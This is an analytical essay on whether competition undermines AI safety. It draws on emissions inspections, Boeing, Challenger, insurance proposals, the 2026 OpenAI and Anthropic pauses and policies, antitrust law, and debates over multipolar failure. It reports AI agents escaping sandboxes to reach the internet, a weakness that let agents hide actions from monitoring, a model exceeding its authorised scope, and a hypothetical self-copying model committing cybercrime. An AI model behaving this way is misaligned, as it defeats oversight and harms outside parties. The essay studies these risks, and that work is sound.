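After a new inspection station opened, air pollution nearby rose by about 20%, but road accidents did not change. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers may notice a fault such as weak brakes even after a lenient inspection, and then repair it or drive more carefully. They don't have the same reason to fix an exhaust that mostly harms other people. The draft estimates that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be if the government gave each local market to a single operator. Companies could still compete for the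 contract, but not for individual drivers.

These results are strong evidence that competition can itself make checking worse, but the competition was among inspectors, not manufacturers. The closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor whom developers choose and pay. If several auditors competed for the work, a strict one might lose it.

Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the amount of competition. The study's models linked fiercer competition to more cheating.

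### Rivalry and the Boeing 737 MAX

Flying became very safe while airlines and aircraft makers competed. Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but that over the past five years the risk of dying on a US airline was almost zero.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main recent exception. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane's larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations. Boeing added software to compensate, but one faulty sensor could trigger it, and pilots didn't know it was there.

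*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, lists production pressure among its five main themes. The others are faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). JURIST's summary, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), links the production pressure to competition, saying that Boeing cut costs because it felt strong pressure to match Airbus's new A320neo.

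The FAA should have been a check on that pressure, but it relied partly on Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and some of them did not tell the agency about potential safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the agency's rules. The committee's staff replied that the rules could hardly be sound if a plane that complied with them crashed twice in five months. Boeing and Airbus had been rivals for decades while flying grew safer, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the crashes. But it made delay expensive for Boeing, which was also doing part of the FAA's work.

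### Disasters without a commercial rival

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven crew members. NASA is a government agency and no company was trying to sell a better shuttle, but the agency had put itself under great pressure to fly often. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had once planned a flight every week and was still aiming for 24 a year by 1990, without providing the resources to meet that schedule. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system.

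The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that after many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The day before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The commission noted that the team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

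NASA faced some competition, because it also launched satellites for paying customers, who could use Europe's Ariane rocket instead. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, which exploded three months after *Challenger* during a test of a safety system, is a clearer case. It belonged to the Soviet state, which had no commercial rival in supplying electricity.

These disasters show that an organisation can neglect safety even without a commercial rival. A government laboratory with a promised completion date could neglect AI safety in the same way. The disasters don't show that rivalry is harmless, since a company can face competition on top of the same internal pressure.

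### Is the cause competition or pressure to deliver?

In each of these failures, people wanted a result, and those who should have checked it had too little power or independence. NASA wanted flights and left its safety staff out of the discussion. Boeing wanted a plane to match its rival's, and it employed some of the people checking that plane. New York's garages inspected the cars of drivers whose repair business they wanted.

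On this view, competition matters as one common source of pressure among others. Research on company finances is consistent with this view. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews studies which found that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Competition can leave a company short of money, but so can a recession or bad management. The evidence on market structure is less consistent. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

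Chile shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A monopoly improved inspections there because drivers could no longer punish a strict station by going elsewhere. The government could have made inspectors more independent in other ways. For example, Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning each driver to a particular station and taxing those who switch. Ending competition between carmakers would not have made inspectors stricter.

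For AI, this supports a modest version of the release claim. Competition can push a developer to deploy a system too early, but so can other pressures, and strong independent checks can contain all of them. It supports the root claim less, because none of these industries became safe by ending competition between manufacturers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Those checks are harder to apply to AI. A regulator can judge a drug by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not, and an emissions test has a numerical limit, but AI has no settled test of this kind. Askell and colleagues point out that developers can't try every input a model might receive, so experts may disagree about whether a particular system is safe.

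AI also changes much faster than aircraft. Investigators had decades to learn from crashes while planes stayed similar enough for the lessons to apply to the next model. Askell and colleagues worry that liability and regulation may not keep up with AI, and that rapid progress could make the race more like a single round than a repeated game. In a repeated game, companies have reason to keep an agreement because they would lose their rivals' future cooperation by breaking it. AI systems can also fail faster than people can respond, as trading software does when it causes a sudden market crash.

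Many of the harms from AI alignment failures would fall on outsiders, as exhaust fumes do in Chile. A dangerous medicine, by contrast, mainly hurts the patients who take it, and their doctors can stop prescribing it.

### Can insurers do the checking?

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Liability law deters such a company less. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would lose money by spending $500 million a year to remove the danger, although society would gain.

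Trout argues that compulsory insurance could correct this. If an insurer covered the full amount and priced the risk accurately, the developer would pay about $1 billion a year, and the $500 million precaution would become well worth paying for. Insurance must be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy cover for damage it would never have to pay for.

Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout says that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Carmakers have less reason to pay for such research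 because their rivals would benefit too. An insurer has no stake in which of its customers does best, so it can pay for research that helps them all.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. One hypothetical example he published in December 2025 is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later was less severe, but it also began in a test and harmed a company that had no part in the test.

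Insurers have often failed at this role. Some underprice risks to win customers, and some help companies avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. A developer free to choose its insurer could look for a lenient one, as drivers look for a lenient garage. Trout therefore wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer for the major developers, preferably a mutual, owned by its customers. It would cover only catastrophic risks, and a developer could not meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Like Barahona and colleagues, he would limit competition among the checkers but not among the companies they check.

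The nuclear industry is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US government promised to cover part of the cost of a nuclear accident, and later phased this out so that the industry would bear more of the risk. Trout credits the programme with encouraging private insurance. But the government charged almost flat rates for its cover, which did not reward the more careful operators.

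Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would presumably benefit from more demand for insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal covers only accidents, because companies can't insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose. To reward a developer for making a model safer, an insurer would also need a way to tell that the model is safer. Askell and colleagues warn that some AI disasters could cost more than any insurer could pay. In that case the insurer would also be judgment-proof, and would have the same reason as the developer to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

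## Can a developer slow down when its rivals do not?

Compulsory insurance, like regulation, would put the burden of caution on every developer at the same time. Without such a requirement, each company has to decide how cautious it can be while its rivals carry on. If competition determines that decision, companies would loosen their safety rules when rivals threaten to pass them, and would seldom stop valuable work by choice. The record of OpenAI and Anthropic is mixed. Both have included provisions about rivals in their safety policies, but in 2026 both also paused some work, and OpenAI held back a finished model.

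### What the safety policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards for models that could help cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

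The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. The reasoning is much weaker for alignment failures. An agent that escapes from OpenAI is no less harmful if another has already escaped from a rival, so the two dangers add up. If OpenAI kept to its own condition about overall risk, it could seldom use the clause to relax its protections against misaligned models.

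OpenAI does not specify how much stronger its safeguards must remain than the rival's, so the least careful developer could lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI did not mention using the clause when it explained its August 2026 pause. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to rivals, but not that a rival has ever made it weaken a safeguard.

Anthropic changed its policy more radically. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary procedures. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm"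 without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with two lists: what it will do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, which is roughly one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had dramatically sped up AI progress.

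| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it can |
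| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it makes no promise about the one that worries critics most, a close race against a careless rival.

This is unusually direct support for the release claim, because a developer says in advance that a close rival would affect its decisions. But the statement covers only what Anthropic is willing to promise, and the company might be more cautious in practice. Anthropic also had other reasons to abandon the old policy, including thresholds that were hard to apply.

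### Is slowing down alone pointless?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

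The argument assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that they would if the developer's commitment to slow down was convincing, while Gan's model predicts that they would slow down only partially.

The argument also assumes that a company must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research. Some research doesn't require this. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, did most of their work on a small open model. But some failures may appear only in the newest systems, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Finally, every developer can regard itself as the responsible one. If they all accept the argument, none of them pauses, including those whose pause would have made the world safer.

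A company's promise of restraint can influence its rivals only if they believe it, and the dispute over Anthropic's old pledge makes such promises harder to believe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an insider who pushed for the new policy wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

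A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He thinks attributing the change to competitive pressure is an oversimplification, but he does not think it is wrong.

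### What the companies paused in 2026

Despite these policies, both companies stopped or delayed some of their work during 2026. The table lists the main cases they have made public.

| Date | What the company held back | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | To secure its research systems, extend monitoring and gather more evidence of alignment | Smaller training runs and tests |
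| From 7 August | OpenAI's development of GPT-6 Astra, which it slowed | Less than four weeks until release on 3 September | It could not rule out critical hacking abilities | Astra work that met the new security rules |
| Disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | To improve alignment and security after its test incidents | Other model development |
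| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | Work on less capable models |
| Reported on 28 September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Development under stricter rules |

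According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's first pause began with a broader stop. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided, workload by workload, what could safely resume, and gave priority to safety research. A significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold even after the largest one restarted.

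OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack, so the model's slowdown had a separate cause. The company's framework calls on it to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead slowed development while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out critical capabilities, which allowed for the milder response.

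OpenAI has ended its September pause. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Training now runs without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

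During an 11-day pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI could learn quickly from this exercise because an escape is easy to recognise. Eleven days would reveal much less about whether a model's good behaviour in tests was genuine.

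The pause didn't settle whether the protections are adequate. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

### Did the companies choose to slow down?

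Public exposure probably explains some of these decisions. OpenAI's first training pause came after an attack on another company had become public, and Anthropic announced its own pauses a month after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organisations. By September, OpenAI was also facing investigations, so carrying on as usual would have been hard to defend.

Other decisions came before the exposure. Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month in April, well before it disclosed any of the incidents. On 20 July, a day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that its tests before deployment had not caught. The evidence about Astra's hacking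 abilities came from OpenAI's own evaluations, so it could have kept that evidence private for longer. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

A voluntary pause can serve a developer's own interests. Agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems in July, so the company was protecting itself as well as outsiders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals slow down when the danger to their own profits is high enough. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could also have made commercial sense, because customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts don't want it to exceed its authority.

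The pauses delayed OpenAI's research, and the company estimated that monitoring now takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Unlike the delays, the monitoring continues after training resumes, and a rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to Forkast.

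OpenAI's rivals did not immediately follow. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own, but these were for security reasons, not to match OpenAI.

These cases refute the strongest version of the economic argument, in which no developer can stop anything while its rivals continue. They don't show that a developer can stop for long. OpenAI's two main training pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas Gan's model of a coordinated slowdown extends the most dangerous period of AI development by 51 months. OpenAI still released Astra in early September, after the August pause (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).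 GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a long delay, but there OpenAI gave up an upgrade to a model it already sold, not its place in the market. A harder test would be a developer that waited many months while a competitor sold something clearly better.

### The calls to slow down together

Company leaders increasingly say they want a joint slowdown, even as their companies prepare to raise money for faster growth. In June 2026, three days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published an essay arguing that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a global body should ultimately be able to help slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI announced its own share filing the same day, according to the Hindustan Times.

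In July, the leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios notes that "pacing" is a milder word than "pausing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Pressure also came from employees. When Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at the company, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% higher chance of surviving. These statements are evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry is racing because they think the danger is small.

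Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that development needed to slow. But Anthropic committed by itself only to giving outside evaluators early access, a step Altman promised to match. Evaluators may find problems that justify a delay, but giving them access doesn't require anyone to slow down.

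*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) explains why critics doubt the companies will go further. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI of more than $7 trillion over five years, and the companies have to earn a return on it. OpenAI and Anthropic also need steadily better models to justify the prices they hope to get for their shares, and to keep customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download. Mills adds that some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share investors or funders with it, which weakens trust in the one step the companies have agreed to take.

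President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The White House accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and doesn't limit speed.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Some sceptics think OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons, not safety ones, to postpone their share sales. A more general suspicion is that leading companies would benefit if everyone agreed to move slowly. They could keep their customers longer and spend less on the next model, much as members of a cartel profit by producing less.

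Whether restraint would favor the leading developers depends on its form. A limit on only the most advanced models would let smaller developers catch up, which would hurt the leaders. Expensive audits for every developer would burden small companies more, and so protect the leaders. Anthropic writes that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. That would answer part of the objection, but Anthropic would benefit if regulators ignored its recommendation. Suspicion of the leaders' motives also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a slowdown could be both profitable for them and good for everyone else.

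### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among developers to slow down could also be illegal, because it resembles a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the delay as a limit on output.

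A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in an industry should take the argument to Congress. A pause to prevent a catastrophe would be a more sympathetic case, but the companies would still run a legal risk.

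The simplest way round the problem is for a government to set the limit, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law. Anthropic prefers a version of this in which outside bodies decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. Anthropic suggests that, until governments act, standards organisations or auditors could do this on a voluntary basis. Companies would still have to avoid using such a body to set a common release schedule.

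Companies could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a planned agreement, although private parties could still sue. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements between AI developers. The Defense Production Act already offers a legal defence to companies that act under a government-approved voluntary agreement, but officials would have to decide that the Act suited AI safety agreements.

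Two less ambitious options need no new law. Companies can share information about security flaws and develop common tests, which carries less legal risk than agreeing on speed but does not slow the race. Or each company can decide separately to match its rivals' caution, as Anthropic does in its conditional commitments. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its conditions apply. For example, OpenAI did not disclose for three weeks that it had restarted its training, so a rival that had slowed down in response to the pause would not have known that it was over.

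## Could AI systems that each serve their owner still bring disaster through competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 because their systems had done, or might do, things that nobody at the companies wanted. The structural claim is that competition among owners could bring disaster even if every system did what its owner wanted. Andrew Critch made the best-known case for it in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A multipolar world has several powerful AI developers, states or systems, none of which dominates.

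### The restaurant and the production web

A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. To keep one person from going, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch thinks some dangers from AI are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not avert them and might be harder than changing the conditions that all companies face.

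He illustrates the idea with a story about a "production web". Technology companies sell software that studies a business's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade mostly with each other. Together with robotic factories, they form a self-sufficient network. One company then develops a version that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all human workers, who leave with generous payouts.

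At first people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

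Critch then retells the story with different agents taking the steps.

| Version | What gets automated first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then engineering | Companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need |
| 1b | Engineering, then management | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management, then engineering | Some banks automate too. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their rules or decline |
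| 1d | Deal-making, by software organisations that trade on their own | Governments respond slowly because people are getting free goods and houses. Factories are spreading across the Earth by the second year |

All four versions end with human extinction. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure acting as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. He argues that it eliminates slower ways of producing things, no matter who uses them, and that humans are slower than the machines.

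Critch wrote all the versions, so their shared ending illustrates his idea but is not evidence that real economies would behave this way. One reader who admired the post pointed out that it assumes businesses must always adopt the most efficient method. In practice, large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

Critch offers two explanations of the disaster. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none bearing most of the responsibility. The corresponding remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to produce more led to processes that took control away from humans and eventually wiped them out. The remedy here is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative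 ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradiction, and he considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

### Would an aligned company let its shareholders die?

Several alignment researchers replied under the post that Critch's story depended on an ordinary technical failure. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management software and automated companies were not aligned with their own users. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different users might interact in ways that left all the users worse off, but did not find that problem in the story.

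Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. Such a company might automate completely, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as any other, but its shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, he argued, its AI systems would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board, because the outcome would be catastrophic for the company's owners.

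Critch answered with a story in which an automated chief executive at first meets the company's directors regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them more and more often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. The chief executive follows its instructions throughout, but the company as a whole drifts away from human interests.

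He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He prefers to think of it as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding numbers near 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is nearly zero.

This arithmetic assumes that each decision loses a little of the remaining alignment and that nothing restores it. If a board meeting brought alignment back to 1 after every hundred decisions, alignment would never fall below about 0.99. The calculation therefore supports Critch's worry about boards that stop checking, but it doesn't show that small imperfections always accumulate into a disaster.

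Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he still called the automated chief executive misaligned. He said that a system that keeps its owner satisfied with each decision while moving ever further from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment researchers try to prevent. He said the same of a system that takes someone's property and returns it only if the owner checks every day.

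If intent alignment means trying to do what one's principal wants, the chief executive is intent-aligned when it warns the board and accepts the order to work faster, but not by the time its company is using up the water its shareholders drink. Critch said that the machines' alignment with human values would have declined by then, with each board endorsing the decline while wishing that others would stop. So his story is partly a version of the release claim.

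Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for an alignment research newsletter, made a similar point. He thought the story was plausible only if both coordination and intent alignment failed. Critch agreed. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was about how much work check-ins take. If a few people can do them in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why the board gives them up. If they take as much work as training the system did, the underlying problem is technical.

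### How quickly would careful owners lose ground?

Critch thought that organisations with no purpose except acquiring resources would tend to beat those that cared about other things. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He said that person's share would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

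If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, this overstates the loss. When the economy grows by a factor *G*, with an average saving rate of *a*, a person who saves at rate *s* ends up with their original share multiplied by

*G*<sup>*s*/*a* − 1</sup>.

In Christiano's example this is 10,000<sup>−0.04</sup>, or about 0.69, so the person loses about 31% of their share. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold for them to lose half. The table applies the same formula to other savers.

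| Saving rate (average 99%) | Growth in the saver's own wealth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

The correction strengthens Christiano's point, because it means owners who spend a few percent more than their rivals on human needs fall behind even more slowly than he said. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

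But the calculation covers only spending. It assumes that careful owners earn the same return on each dollar they invest, while Critch's boards worried about the return. Suppose human oversight makes a company grow 20% more slowly than the economy. By the same formula, the company keeps 16% of its original share after the economy grows 10,000-fold. Slower growth from oversight therefore matters much more than the expense of feeding people. Christiano believed that preserving human values would require giving up very little unless intent alignment turned out to be hard.

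A small share can also hurt people who are getting richer. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, the 50% saver would be 105 times wealthier but could buy only about 1% as much land.

Critch offered another reason why careful owners might lose. In his example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a group emerges in one that cares only about efficiency, and its companies grow faster. The other society copies those companies to keep up, and the efficiency-minded groups in both come to have more in common with each other than with the societies around them. Each step is too small to prompt the leaders to negotiate. Christiano doubted that the groups would cooperate, because competition would discourage it. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would earn less than one that sold them.

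### Would honest advisers stop it?

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model discussed earlier, thought governments would step in. AI systems aligned well enough not to lie to their owners about humanity's coming extinction would tell the leaders of the major powers that those leaders would die too. Those governments have invaded small countries and regulated companies for much less serious reasons. He thought the major powers were few enough to reach a bargain and strong enough to accept a large safety tax while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He added that this could change if AI allowed tiny companies or countries to match the superpowers.

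Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He also conceded that competitive pressures were the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe". This second concession is the release claim, which he accepted even though he rejected Critch's story as evidence for the structural claim.

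Another commenter described a war that honest advice might not prevent. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but less competent than everyone believes. The systems recommend automatic threats in good faith, the leaders agree, and something triggers them. The reply was that leaders probably wouldn't delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and that an AI powerful enough to be given control of weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter wasn't convinced, since leaders who had seen a system succeed at other tasks might assume it could handle this one too, especially if a rival was already using such a system.

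In 2021 Critch stated his estimates as bets. He gave at least a 10% chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humans involuntarily died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power or system would take over the world. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic, and saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. These are personal judgements, and the 10% and 50% estimates describe somewhat different events.

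Shulman's argument depends on leaders believing the warnings. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown, but this is a weak test of whether leaders would believe them, because the executives were describing a possible danger and he could suspect their motives. Leaders might find it harder to ignore a trusted AI adviser that predicted their own deaths.

### Gradual disempowerment

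*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need human work and thought. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

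If AI does the work better, this dependence disappears. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to rivals that hand decisions to AI, and a state that does so risks falling behind other states. This shift to AI decision-making can happen without anyone plotting it, even while each AI system does what it is told.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that efforts to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government's payments, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens.

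The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well, perhaps better than today, but have little say over how the economy develops. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford even necessities.

Competition is only part of this account. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to automate their bureaucracies because machines are cheaper, and to automate their police because machines don't disobey orders. A ruler with no foreign rival would still have both reasons, and a monopolist would still have reason to replace its staff with something cheaper. Ending competition would therefore slow the process they describe but might not stop it.

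### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the most detailed criticism. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. People who lose their wages may still own shares, land and AI systems, and could have aligned AI invest for them. Competition among AI systems might drive their wages down to the cost of running them, so the systems could save nothing. Because ownership is unequal, wealth would probably become extremely concentrated, but some humans would still be in charge.

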